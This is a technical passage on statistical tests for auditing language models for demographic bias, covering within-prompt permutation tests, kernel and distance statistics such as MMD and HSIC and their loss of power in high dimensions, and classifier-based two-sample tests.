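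Free shuffling usually reduces power in this design. Some shuffles give one group more replies to the technical prompts by chance. This creates large differences that the real design rules out, which can make a real effect harder to detect. Dividing the sample size by a design effect would also be a mistake here. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about comparing several models on the same prompts, where clustering by prompt improves precision.

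Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, used within-prompt shuffling to test models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They showed each fictional profile under names signalling six combinations of race and sex. They write the score for profile s and group g as

X = μ + α_s + β_g + ε,

where α_s is the effect of the profile, β_g is the effect of the group and ε is random noise. If all the β_g are equal, the six scores for a profile are exchangeable, however much the profiles differ.

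Shuffling labels within a profile cannot change the gap between its highest and lowest scores, so the natural statistic for this design, the average of that gap over profiles, always gives p = 1. Morla and colleagues instead used the range of the six group averages. They rejected equality in four of their hiring tests after correcting for multiple testing, and white men's names scored lowest in each. The effects were small, at most 0.31 times the standard deviation of the noise between repeated calls.

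Their formula has no term for the individual name. If an audit uses the same two names with every prompt, within-prompt shuffling can show that those names get different replies, but it can't separate the effect of sex from the effect of the names. Drawing new names for every prompt solves this, provided that each shuffle gives all the replies to one name the same label.

### Random assignment and observational data

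When the auditor assigns the cues at random, that random assignment justifies the shuffles. If the signature has no effect on the replies, they would have had the same distribution under any assignment, and the labels are just the outcome of the auditor's randomisation. Different replies can have different distributions, so a model update halfway through the audit does not invalidate the test. The shuffles have to follow the same scheme as the assignment, so an auditor who randomised within prompts must also shuffle within prompts.

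An experiment can lose this protection by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models judge applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When they reran a subset with reworded instructions, the raw racial difference was −0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the groups in that subset had received different applications. After they separated the effect of race from that of the application, the difference shrank to −0.01.

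With observational data, nobody assigned the attribute. Suppose the auditor tests summaries of parliamentary speeches, and women speak more often about health. Shuffling the sex labels breaks every link between sex and the other variables, including topic. A rejection is still good evidence against X ⊥ A, as long as the auditor shuffles labels between speakers rather than between individual speeches. But the difference in topics alone could explain the rejection, so it is not evidence against X ⊥ A | Z.

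Shuffling within topics tests the second statement only if speeches on the same topic are exchangeable between women and men. That is doubtful for a broad topic. Within "health", one group might talk mostly about maternity care and the other about hospital budgets.

### Other names and other prompts

An auditor who tests a single prompt can get a valid p-value for that prompt and learn nothing about others. The difference in the ECE replies, for instance, disappeared when the prompt said "some" instead of "5". Psychologists have known a version of this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher commits it by testing a few words, treating them as if the choice didn't matter, and drawing a conclusion about all words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the idea to language models. Brain-imaging researchers often make the same mistake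 with pictures and sounds. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, standardised effects frequently shrank by half or more once the analysis treated the stimuli as a sample.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population. Repeated answers to one question then count as a cluster, and so do questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the clusters tripled the standard error.

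An audit with many replies per prompt can use two different tests. One shuffles individual replies within each prompt to test whether the cue makes a difference on any of these prompts. With a suitable statistic and enough data, this test will reject the null hypothesis even if the differences cancel out across prompts.

To test for a consistent difference over prompts of this kind, the auditor either swaps all the replies for women's names with all the replies for men's names or leaves both sets in place, for each prompt. This test is valid if the prompts are a random sample and, under the null hypothesis, differences in either direction are equally likely. With n prompts there are 2ⁿ possible arrangements, so a one-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least five prompts.

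Neither test helps if the sample comes from too narrow a population. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compares three lists of names that hardly overlap. For a given racial group, the shifts in the models' answers across prompts correlated at about 0.99 between lists. This is weaker evidence that results carry over to new names than it seems, because the shifts for Black and White users' names also correlated at about 0.99 with each other, so much of the agreement may come from adding any name at all. Rewriting the prompts in African American English gave shifts that correlated at only about 0.49 with those from other cues to the same group. A random sample of names therefore supports conclusions only about names, not about other ways of signalling a group.

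### How much wording matters

The wording of test sentences can affect bias scores. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the fill-in-the-blank sentences that researchers used to test the language model RoBERTa. For example, they changed "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" to "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation". Of 40 rewritten sentences for sentiment analysis, 13 changed the conclusion about gender bias. Nine of them lost a significant difference, three gained one and one reversed it. The reversal is stronger evidence that wording matters than the other twelve changes, because sampling noise alone can move a result across the significance threshold.

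*BiAxisBias* (2026) separates the effect of wording from random variation between identical calls. It tested whether models agreed with various statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question. An average of 10.5% of answers changed at least once across three different wordings, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording would therefore have appeared without rewording. Bias scores still varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, depending on the model, though the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

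The direction of bias seems more stable than its size. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) reports English bias scores for GPT-4.1-mini between 0.264 and 0.475 under three wordings, and every score for every model was positive. In Bangla, however, one model went from the least biased of three to the most biased when the wording changed, although a change of serving software may have contributed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that two paraphrases had almost no effect on racial differences in hiring scores, once they compared the same applications.

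Rewording can also change which replies the auditor can analyse. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had two current closed models rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents. Neither model showed weaker bias under the original wording than under the rewordings, which suggests that their developers had not trained them to pass that test. But when the prompts gave the places as coordinates, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate on intelligence from 10% to 61%. If an auditor drops the refusals, the scores from the two wordings cover very different sets of places.

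## Kernel and distance statistics in high dimensions

The power of a permutation test depends on the statistic T. For example, the distance between the groups' average vectors misses differences in spread and in how features such as topic and style combine. Kernel and distance statistics compare whole distributions, using only the similarities or distances between pairs of replies. With enough data, they can detect any difference between the distributions. But with hundreds of coordinates and a realistic number of replies, they may detect little more than differences in averages.

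### The maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two observations. The usual choice for vectors is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2γ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how fast it falls.

Let U and U′ be independent draws from P₀, and V and V′ independent draws from P₁. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the square root of

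MMD² = E[k(U, U′)] + E[k(V, V′)] − 2E[k(U, V)].

This is the average similarity within each group, added up, minus twice the average similarity between groups. If P₀ = P₁, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With n replies u_i from one group and m replies v_j from the other, the simplest estimate is

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j k(u_i, u_j) + (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j k(v_i, v_j) − (2/nm) Σ_i Σ_j k(u_i, v_j).

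For example, one group of two replies has technicality scores of 5 and 5, and another has scores of 2 and 8. Both groups average 5. The six pairwise distances are 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 6, and γ is set to their median, 3. Then k(5, 5) = 1, k(5, 2) = k(5, 8) = 0.607 and k(2, 8) = 0.135.

- Within the first group, the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.
- Within the second group, it is (1 + 1 + 0.135 + 0.135)/4 = 0.568.
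- Between the groups, it is 0.607.

The estimate of MMD² is 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.35.

This estimate is too high on average because the sums within each group include every reply's similarity with itself, which is always 1. The expected excess is (1 − E[k(U, U′)])/n + (1 − E[k(V, V′)])/m. An unbiased version leaves those terms out and averages over the remaining n(n − 1) and m(m − 1) pairs. For the four scores it gives 1 + 0.135 − 1.213 = −0.08. The true MMD² cannot be negative, so four replies are too few to estimate it reliably.

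In a permutation test with equal group sizes, the biased and unbiased MMD estimates give the same p-value. The total similarity over all pairs is the same in every shuffle, so both estimates depend only on the similarity between the groups. With four 5s in one group and 2, 8, 2, 8 in the other, 14 of the 70 possible relabellings give an MMD at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.2. The relabellings that give a larger MMD put both 2s in one group and both 8s in the other. At this bandwidth, the resulting difference in means raises the MMD more than the real difference in spread does.

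The bias does matter when someone compares raw scores. *Beyond Job Titles* (Cao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the biased formula on embeddings of job advertisements to choose which groups to give a language model to compare. It did not treat the scores as significance tests, and it required at least 30 advertisements per group. If two typical texts have a similarity of 0.6, two groups of 30 from the same distribution score 0.027 on average, and two groups of 300 score 0.0027. Small groups therefore tend to rank higher even when their distributions are the same.

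### HSIC and distance covariance

The MMD compares two groups, but an attribute such as age has many values. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds a second kernel, l, for the attribute. If (X′, A′) and (X″, A″) are independent copies of (X, A), then

HSIC = E[k(X, X′) l(A, A′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(A, A′)] − 2E[k(X, X′) l(A, A″)].

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether people with similar attributes get similar replies. To estimate it from N replies, the auditor makes an N × N table of similarities between replies and another of similarities between attribute values. In each table, the auditor subtracts the row average and the column average from every entry, then adds back the table's overall average. The estimate is the average product of entries in the same position in the two centred tables.

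Distance covariance uses the same formulas but replaces the two kernels with the distances ‖X − X′‖ and |A − A′|. Its two-group counterpart is the energy distance, 2E‖U − V‖ − E‖U − U′‖ − E‖V − V′‖. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) explains that every suitable kernel has a matching distance that gives the same statistic, so results about one family usually carry over to the other.

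With a two-valued attribute, HSIC is just a rescaled MMD. Let l(a, a′) be 1 if two people are in the same group and 0 otherwise, and suppose the groups are equally large. Write K₀₀ and K₁₁ for the average similarities within the groups and K₀₁ for the average between them. The three terms of HSIC are then

- (K₀₀ + K₁₁)/4,
- (K₀₀ + K₁₁ + 2K₀₁)/8,
- −(K₀₀ + K₁₁ + 2K₀₁)/4.

When the two groups are the same size, HSIC equals (K₀₀ + K₁₁ − 2K₀₁)/8, which is MMD²/8. If group 1 has share π, HSIC is 2π²(1 − π)² times MMD². Distance covariance is the same multiple of the energy distance. Shuffling the labels doesn't change π, and so doesn't change this factor, so in the running example an auditor gets the same p-value from HSIC as from the MMD.

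### Characteristic kernels and the bandwidth

Every valid kernel corresponds to a list of features φ, possibly infinite, with k(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y). The MMD is the distance between the two groups' average features. If k is the plain dot product x · y, the features are the coordinates themselves, so the MMD is the distance between the average vectors. It is zero for two groups with scores 5, 5 and 2, 8, because both groups average 5. Cosine similarity is the dot product of rescaled vectors, so it also misses any difference that leaves the averages of those vectors equal.

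A characteristic kernel is one for which the MMD is zero only if P₀ = P₁. The Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/γ), are both characteristic. With a characteristic kernel, the power of the permutation test against any fixed difference approaches 1 as the sample grows. The sample size needed for high power depends heavily on the bandwidth.

If γ is very small, each reply is similar only to itself, and all the averages over distinct pairs are close to zero. If γ is very large, the Gaussian kernel is almost linear in squared distance, and the MMD measures only the difference in averages. Most users set γ to the median of all pairwise distances. This keeps the permutation test valid because shuffling the labels does not change those distances.

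Reddi and colleagues found that the median distance between points worked about as well as any bandwidth for Gaussian data with a Gaussian kernel. It worked badly for Laplace-distributed data with a Laplace kernel, where the MMD shrank exponentially with the number of coordinates. Much of that failure seems avoidable. Their proof uses a kernel in the L¹ distance (the sum of absolute differences over coordinates), but they set the bandwidth to the median Euclidean distance, which is far smaller. The median L¹ distance grows at the rate they found to be best for the bandwidth.

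### Why power falls with dimension

Shuffling controls the false alarm rate in high dimensions, but it doesn't prevent a loss of power. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) reports false alarm rates between 4.5% and 7.3% at the 5% level in simulations with 500 coordinates. The spread comes mostly from the limited number of runs.

Whether power falls depends on how the difference between the groups changes as coordinates are added. Suppose one group is centred at the origin and the other at (1, 1, …, 1). Each new coordinate adds evidence, and power may hardly fall. Reddi and colleagues point out that some favourable simulations in earlier work had this design. They propose keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant instead, since it governs how hard the problem is for any test. For Gaussian groups, this means centring the second group at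 (1, 0, …, 0), so every further coordinate adds only noise.

For two Gaussian groups with variance σ² in each of d coordinates and centres a distance Δ apart, they derive

MMD² ≈ Δ² / [γ²(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)].

With γ = σ√d, roughly the median choice, this is about Δ²/(eσ²d). For Δ = σ = 1, it falls from 0.03 with 10 coordinates to 0.0004 with 1,000. The noise in the estimate shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√d, so an auditor needs about ten times as many replies with 1,000 coordinates as with 10. In simulations, Reddi and colleagues found the same decline for differences in variance and for distance covariance.

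"On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High ..." attributes the belief that dimension does not affect these tests to a confusion between estimating a statistic and testing whether it is zero. The error in estimating the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has a bound that does not depend on the dimension d, but that bound does not help a test detect a difference when the MMD itself shrinks towards zero as d grows.

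### Which differences remain detectable

As the number of coordinates grows, the MMD stays more sensitive to differences in group averages than to other kinds of difference. A squared distance is a sum over d coordinates. If these are independent and normal with equal variances, the standard deviation of squared distances is √(2/d) times their mean, or 4.5% of the mean for 1,000 coordinates. Any smooth kernel is nearly linear in squared distance over such a narrow range, so the MMD reduces to a comparison of averages.

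Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, proved the corresponding result for two long vectors. When both have many coordinates and there are few observations, the sample distance covariance is approximately

(1/τ) Σ_i Σ_j cov²(x_i, y_j),

where x_i and y_j are single coordinates of the two vectors and τ is a scaling constant. HSIC with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel has the same form. Covariance measures only linear dependence, so both statistics lose the ability to detect anything else, which was the reason for using them.

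In one simulation, each coordinate of the second vector is the square of the matching coordinate of the first. The first vector therefore determines the second, but all the covariances between them are zero. The table below shows the power of each test with 60 observations at the 5% level. The last column is for a test that sums a separate distance covariance for every pair of coordinates.

| Coordinates of the first vector | Distance covariance | HSIC, Gaussian | HSIC, Laplace | Coordinate by coordinate |
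|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, independent | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30, independent | 35% | 36% | 78% | 100% |
| 30, correlated | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

This theorem doesn't cover the running example, because a two-valued attribute is not a long vector, but Zhu and Shao's does. They show that permutation tests using the energy distance or the MMD reach full power if either the average squared difference in coordinate means or the average difference in coordinate variances stays away from zero as the number of coordinates p grows. The variance differences can cancel if one group varies more in some coordinates and less in others. If the corresponding sums over coordinates are both small compared with √(p/nm), and the sample sizes grow much more slowly than p, power falls to the test's level or below.

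If education and engineering in the topic-and-style table are coded as 0 and 1, and plain and technical likewise, the two lists have the same means and variances in both coordinates. On these two coordinates alone, the MMD² is (1 − exp(−1/(2γ²)))², which is 0.15 for γ = 1 and about 1/(4γ⁴) when γ is large. The median bandwidth grows like √p as noise coordinates are added, so the signal from the combination of topic and style shrinks at least as fast as 1/p², compared with 1/p for a shift in one average.

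### How far this applies to text embeddings

Both theorems require the coordinates to be only weakly dependent, so that distances concentrate around one value. Embeddings of texts on a limited range of subjects may not satisfy this, because they vary mostly in a few directions. The Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, which do not change when the vectors are rotated. How closely the distances concentrate therefore depends on the number of directions with substantial variance rather than the number of coordinates.

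A common measure is the effective dimension, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. For normal data, the condition in Zhu and colleagues' theorem amounts to this number being large. In Cao and colleagues' job advertisements, the first two principal directions together hold between 11.6% and 14.8% of the variance. A share of 11.6% limits the effective dimension to at most about 150, and a share of 14.8% limits it to at most about 90. With an effective dimension of 90, squared distances would vary by about 15% around their mean, several times more than with 1,000 independent coordinates.

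The theorems also assume small samples. When the sample sizes n and m grow, Zhu and Shao require the product nm to be small compared with the number of coordinates, p. Two groups of 500 replies give a product of 250,000, far more than the number of coordinates in any common embedding, so their result does not establish what happens in an audit of that size. In the simulations, correlation between coordinates raised the power of distance covariance with 30 coordinates from 35% to 82%, still below the 99% it had with five.

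This is only partly reassuring, because if the prompts cover many subjects, the main directions will reflect subject. A slight change of tone towards one group may then lie in a direction with little variance, for which the median bandwidth is far too wide. Cai, Lei and Roeder (2021), in *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Independence Test for High Dimension Data*, similarly argue that statistics of this family often miss a signal hidden among many noise dimensions. They train a classifier to look for it instead.

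An auditor can check how serious the problem is by plotting the pairwise squared distances. If nearly all of them are within a few percent of their mean, failing to reject is weak evidence that the groups match in anything except averages and overall spread. The auditor can also run the test on only the leading principal directions. The p-value stays valid if the auditor computes these directions from the pooled replies without the labels, but the test will miss any difference in the other directions.

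### Comparing coordinates one at a time

Zhu and colleagues recommend the statistic in the last column of the table. It loses a little power if the dependence is linear. They show that, for normal data with independent coordinates within each vector, its signal is at least 79% of that in ordinary distance covariance. To compare two groups, Zhu and Shao get a similar effect by replacing the Euclidean distance with the L¹ distance, which can reveal any difference in the distribution of a single coordinate. When they compared normal coordinates with others that had the same mean and variance but a different shape, only the L¹ test detected the difference.

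Neither remedy helps with combinations such as topic and style. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) extends the idea from single coordinates to small groups of them, but someone has to choose the groups. There is no obvious way to do that for an embedding, because its coordinates usually have no individual meaning. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that when the sample size is fixed and the dimension grows, no test can detect every kind of dependence.

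### Learned and aggregated kernels

The auditor can also fit the kernel to the data, using half of the replies to choose a bandwidth or to train a neural network whose outputs go into the kernel. The goal is a large MMD relative to its standard error. The auditor then fixes the kernel, computes the MMD on the other half and shuffles the labels only within that half. A learned kernel can concentrate on the few directions in which the groups differ, but it leaves only half of the replies for the test.

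All the replies to one name have to go in the same half of the split. Otherwise, a kernel fitted to the quirks of particular names in the first half can detect the same quirks in the second, which would produce false alarms in a test of whether replies to women's and men's names differ in general.

Aggregated tests avoid splitting the data to choose a bandwidth. They compute the MMD at many bandwidths, put the results on a common scale and combine them, for example by taking the largest. The auditor repeats the whole calculation in every shuffle. Aggregated tests need more computation and have somewhat less power than a test using the best single bandwidth, but the auditor could not have known which bandwidth that was.

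### Tests that need no shuffling

Shuffling is necessary because the ordinary MMD is distributed under the null hypothesis as an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables, and the weights depend on the unknown distribution of the replies. *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* (Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas, 2022) introduced the cross-MMD test, which changes the statistic so that its null distribution is approximately standard normal.

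1. Split each group's replies into two halves.
2. Using only the second halves, define f(x) as the average similarity of x to the replies in group 0 minus its average similarity to those in group 1.
3. Compute f for every reply in the first halves, and subtract group 1's average from group 0's.
4. Divide by the estimated standard error, and reject at the 0.05 level if the result is above 1.645.

Once f is fixed, this is an ordinary comparison of two averages. The harder part of the proof shows that the normal approximation also holds when f changes with the sample, when the data determine the bandwidth, and when the dimension is high. Earlier shortcuts, which average the MMD over many small blocks of data, also have a normal null distribution, but they lose more power as the sample grows. The cross-MMD loses a factor of about √2 at any sample size or dimension. In the example of shifted Gaussian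 groups, it needs about 40% more replies for the same power.

In return, the test is hundreds of times faster than one with a few hundred shuffles. This tradeoff is not worthwhile for most chatbot audits, because calls to the model are the main expense. The test makes more sense for an auditor with open weights and a very large number of embeddings. Its guarantee is only approximate in finite samples and assumes independent observations. With several replies per name, the auditor would have to adapt the standard error, whereas with a permutation test they would only need to shuffle whole names.

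Gao and Shao (2021) show in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that the null distribution of the standardised MMD approaches a normal distribution as the dimension and sample sizes grow together. For attributes with many values, *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) gives versions of HSIC and distance covariance that split the sample as the cross-MMD does.

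### Tests using f-divergences

The MMD is best at detecting smooth, widespread differences. If a chatbot treats two groups alike except for an occasional refusal that only one of them gets, the two distributions differ only in one small region. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, designed tests that can be more sensitive to these local differences. They use part of the data to estimate the ratio of the two densities with a kernel method, use the rest to estimate an f-divergence from that ratio, and set the threshold by shuffling. The false positive rate stays within the chosen level at any sample size. Their power guarantee requires the density ratio to be smooth and, for most of the divergences, to stay between two positive limits.

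No single test was best in every experiment. The MMD had the highest power against smooth ripples added to a uniform distribution, followed by a test that aggregates several divergences. A test using a regularised χ² divergence reached 96% power against a narrow spike added to an exponential distribution, with 1,000 observations per group, while the MMD had low power against small spikes.

The hockey-stick divergence allows an auditor to tolerate small differences between groups. It is the largest value of P₀(S) − e^ε P₁(S) over all sets S. If it is zero in both directions with ε = 0.1, no kind of reply is more than 10.5% more common in one group than in the other. Ribero and colleagues compared neural networks retrained on the same data with different batch sizes. MMD tests of exact equality rejected every time, but the hockey-stick test with ε = 0.1 rejected only 40% of the time. Exchangeability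 holds only when the two distributions are equal, so it does not by itself guarantee the level of this test for groups that differ within the tolerance.

These results come from data with few dimensions. The ripples and the spike are in one or two dimensions, and the comparison of neural networks used ten. With ten dimensions, a test using the Kullback–Leibler divergence rejected at most half the time in comparisons where the MMD always rejected. Ribero and colleagues suggest that the dimension may be part of the reason. If so, the test may do even worse on embeddings with hundreds of coordinates.

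## Distribution-free tests built from classifiers and ranks

The null distribution of the MMD depends on how the replies are distributed, so a permutation test needs a new threshold for each data set. A test statistic is distribution-free if its distribution under independence is the same, exactly or in large samples, whatever distribution the data come from. With such a statistic, the auditor can look up the threshold instead of shuffling the data.

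The rank sum is the simplest example. Suppose a grader scores two replies from each list of names, without ties, and the auditor ranks the four scores from 1 to 4. If the scores are independent of the list, list 0 is equally likely to have any two of the four ranks. Its ranks add up to 3, 4, 6 or 7 with probability 1/6 each and to 5 with probability 1/3, whatever the distribution of the scores.

A known null distribution does not guarantee power. If list 0 scores 4 and 6 and list 1 scores 2 and 8, the ranks of each list add up to 5, and collecting more replies of the same kind would not separate the lists. The test also still needs independent observations, and a threshold that treats repeated replies to the same name as independent produces too many false alarms.

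### Predicting the list from the reply

If the replies are independent of the list, nobody can predict the list from a reply better than by guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed a test based on this idea:

1. Label each reply vector with its list, 0 or 1, and put the vectors in random order.
2. Use one part of the data, often half, to train a classifier f that estimates the probability that a vector came from list 1.
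3. For each reply in the other part, guess list 1 if f(x) is above ½ and list 0 otherwise.
4. Compare the share of correct guesses with ½.

Under the null hypothesis, with equal groups, each guess has a 50% chance of being correct, so the number of correct guesses has a binomial distribution. If the classifier gets 116 of 200 held-out replies right, the p-value is about 0.014. The binomial distribution is exact if a coin toss decides which list each request uses. If the auditor fixes the number of replies per list instead, shuffling the held-out labels gives an exact p-value without retraining the classifier.

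Suppose the trained classifier is right with probability ½ + ε on new replies, and the auditor holds out m of them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the power is approximately

Φ((ε√m − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for a level of 0.05. A classifier that is right 55% of the time gives a power of 41% with 200 held-out replies and 94% with 1,000. Moving replies from the held-out part to the training part tends to raise ε but lowers m.

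In one of their experiments, the two samples were research papers on different subjects, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning. A small neural network detected the difference every time in all five comparisons, using 138 to 394 held-out papers. The MMD detected it 88% to 100% of the time. Papers on different subjects presumably differ much more than replies to two lists of names, so an audit would need more data.

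The classifier also helps the auditor interpret a rejection. The best replies to read first are the held-out ones that it assigns to the correct list with the most confidence.

Theory supports the method in at least one simple case, where two Gaussian groups differ only in their means. For such groups, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) found in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* that a test based on the held-out accuracy of a standard linear classifier is "minimax rate-optimal". This means that, in the hardest cases, the sample size it needs is within a constant factor of what the best possible test needs.

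### Why the classifier needs separate data

Lopez-Paz and Oquab credit the idea of testing with a classifier to a 2003 paper by Friedman. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), the original proposal trained the classifier on all the data and then compared the two groups' scores on the same data. Those scores can separate the groups even when the null hypothesis is true. For example, with 200 replies and 768 coordinates, a linear classifier can almost always fit any assignment of labels perfectly.

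Statisticians call this double dipping. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) raises the same problem for a related test, which uses a classifier to distinguish real labels from labels drawn using another model's predicted probabilities. An auditor who wants to train and test on the same replies has to retrain the classifier on every shuffle of the labels.

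As with learned kernels, all the replies to one name have to go in the same part of the split. Even then, the binomial p-value is wrong if held-out replies share names, so the auditor has to compute the p-value by shuffling the labels of whole names. The split leaves fewer names to shuffle.

### AUC instead of accuracy

Accuracy treats a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 0.99. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* lists two drawbacks of these tests, low power from such a coarse statistic and the data lost to splitting. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the estimated probabilities instead. Its test approximates the likelihood ratio test, so in large samples it should not lose information the way accuracy does.

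Accuracy is also misleading when the groups differ in size. If men give 80% of the speeches in a parliament, a classifier that always predicts "man" is right 80% of the time. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) notes that random forests, a common type of classifier, tend to always predict the larger group when nothing separates the groups. One remedy is to add the error rates of the two groups. Under independence, the sum is 1 for every classifier, including the one that always predicts "man", whose error rate is 0 for men and 1 for women.

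Another remedy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a random reply from list 1 gets a higher score than a random reply from list 0, counting ties as half:

AUC = P(f(X₁) > f(X₀)) + ½ P(f(X₁) = f(X₀))

If X is independent of A, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the AUC is ½ for any classifier and any group sizes. With m₀ and m₁ held-out replies in the two groups, the estimated AUC is (R₁ − m₁(m₁ + 1)/2) / (m₀m₁), where R₁ is the rank sum of list 1.

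The AUC usually gives more power too. If the scores are normal with equal variances and slightly different means, and the groups are the same size, a test of accuracy needs about 50% more held-out replies than a test of the AUC for the same power. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) also found higher power for the AUC in simulations with two normal groups.

### Testing explanations for equal treatment

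Mougan and colleagues apply the AUC test to explanations of a model's predictions. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction into contributions from each input feature. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

They define equal treatment as independence between the vector of contributions and A. This implies demographic parity, because the prediction is a function of the contributions. The reverse is not true. For example, a hiring model might add points for experience to points for a test. The totals could have the same distribution in both groups even if one group earned most of its points from experience and the other from the test.

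To check for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second model, an "inspector", to predict A from the contributions, and test whether its AUC on held-out people is ½. For a model that predicts income from US census data, the inspector's AUC was between 0.598 and 0.795 for nine pairs of racial groups, and 0.501 for groups assigned at random. For a model that predicts long commutes, the AUC for distinguishing Asian from Black people was 0.677 using the contributions but 0.502 using the predictions, so a test of demographic parity would have found almost no difference between the two groups.

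They prefer the Brunner–Munzel test to the more familiar Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which assumes that the scores have the same shape of distribution in both groups. This assumption holds under a null hypothesis of independence, because the two distributions are then identical. It can fail when the null hypothesis is only that the AUC is ½, or when the auditor wants a confidence interval for the AUC. Suppose a large group's scores are all nearly equal, and half of a much smaller group's scores lie above them and half below. The AUC is ½, but the variance of its estimate is about three times what the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test assumes. The Brunner–Munzel test avoids this problem by estimating the variance from both sets of scores.

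The test detects when a model relies on features that differ between groups, which may or may not be legitimate. For example, a linear model that gives everyone the same credit for each year of education would fail the test if one group had more education. Ferrara, a co-author of the method, argues that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats the groups differently, but that depends on what "treats" means.

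The AUC also depends on the inspector. When Mougan and colleagues tried seven kinds of inspector on one model, the AUC ranged from 0.631 to 0.786. Apart from sampling error, each AUC is a lower limit on how well the group can be predicted from the contributions.

### Comparing real pairs with shifted pairs

Age has many values, so it doesn't divide people into two groups for a classifier to tell apart. For high-dimensional data, Cai and colleagues (2021) instead train a classifier to distinguish real pairs (X, A) from pairs in which A comes from a different person. If X and A are independent, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution.

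1. Split the observations into two parts, with n₁ in the first and n₂ in the second.
2. In each part, make a shifted copy of the data by moving the column of A values up one place. Each X_i now has the value A_{i+1}, and the last X has the first A.
3. Train a classifier on the real and shifted pairs in the first part. Its output θ(x, a) estimates the probability that the pair (x, a) is real.
4. In the second part, compare the score of every real pair with the score of every shifted pair, and let R be the share of comparisons in which the shifted pair scores higher:

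R = (1/n₂²) Σ_i Σ_j 1{θ(X_i, A_i) < θ(X_j, A_{j+1})}

5. Compute the p-value Φ(√n₂ (R − ½)/σ).

Under independence R is close to ½, and under dependence it should be lower. If the real and shifted pairs were two separate samples, σ² would be 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. But each shifted pair shares its X with one real pair and its A with another, so the formula needs two corrections:

σ² = 1/6 − (2/n₂) Σ_i h(X_i, A_i) h(X_i, A_{i+1}) − (2/n₂) Σ_i h(X_{i+1}, A_{i+1}) h(X_i, A_{i+1})

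Here h(x, a) is ½ minus the share of shifted pairs in the second part that score no higher than (x, a).

Suppose the second part has 400 pairs, R is 0.46, and both corrections are zero. Then σ is 0.408, and the test statistic is 20 × (−0.04)/0.408 = −1.96. The p-value is about 0.025, so the auditor rejects independence at the 0.05 level. If the corrections lowered σ² to 0.12, the same R would give a p-value of about 0.010.

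R also provides information about the strength of the dependence. The total variation distance D between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set. Let μ be the expected value of R for an ideal classifier. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that, in terms of D, is

D/2 ≤ ½ − μ ≤ D.

If an ideal classifier had R = 0.46, D would therefore be between 0.04 and 0.08, ignoring sampling error. A real classifier can't do better than an ideal one, so its result supports only the lower limit.

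This test is a poor choice for a two-valued attribute, and predicting the group directly is better. With two equal groups, half of the shifted pairs still have the correct label, so the distance between real and shifted pairs is only half the distance between P₀ and P₁.

### When the shifted-pairs test is valid

A bad classifier reduces the test's power, but the false alarm rate still approaches the chosen level in large samples, because under independence no classifier can tell real pairs from shifted ones. X and A each have the same distribution in the real and shifted pairs, so the classifier has to learn the relationship between them. Cai and colleagues warn that linear methods such as logistic regression do this badly, and they use neural networks.

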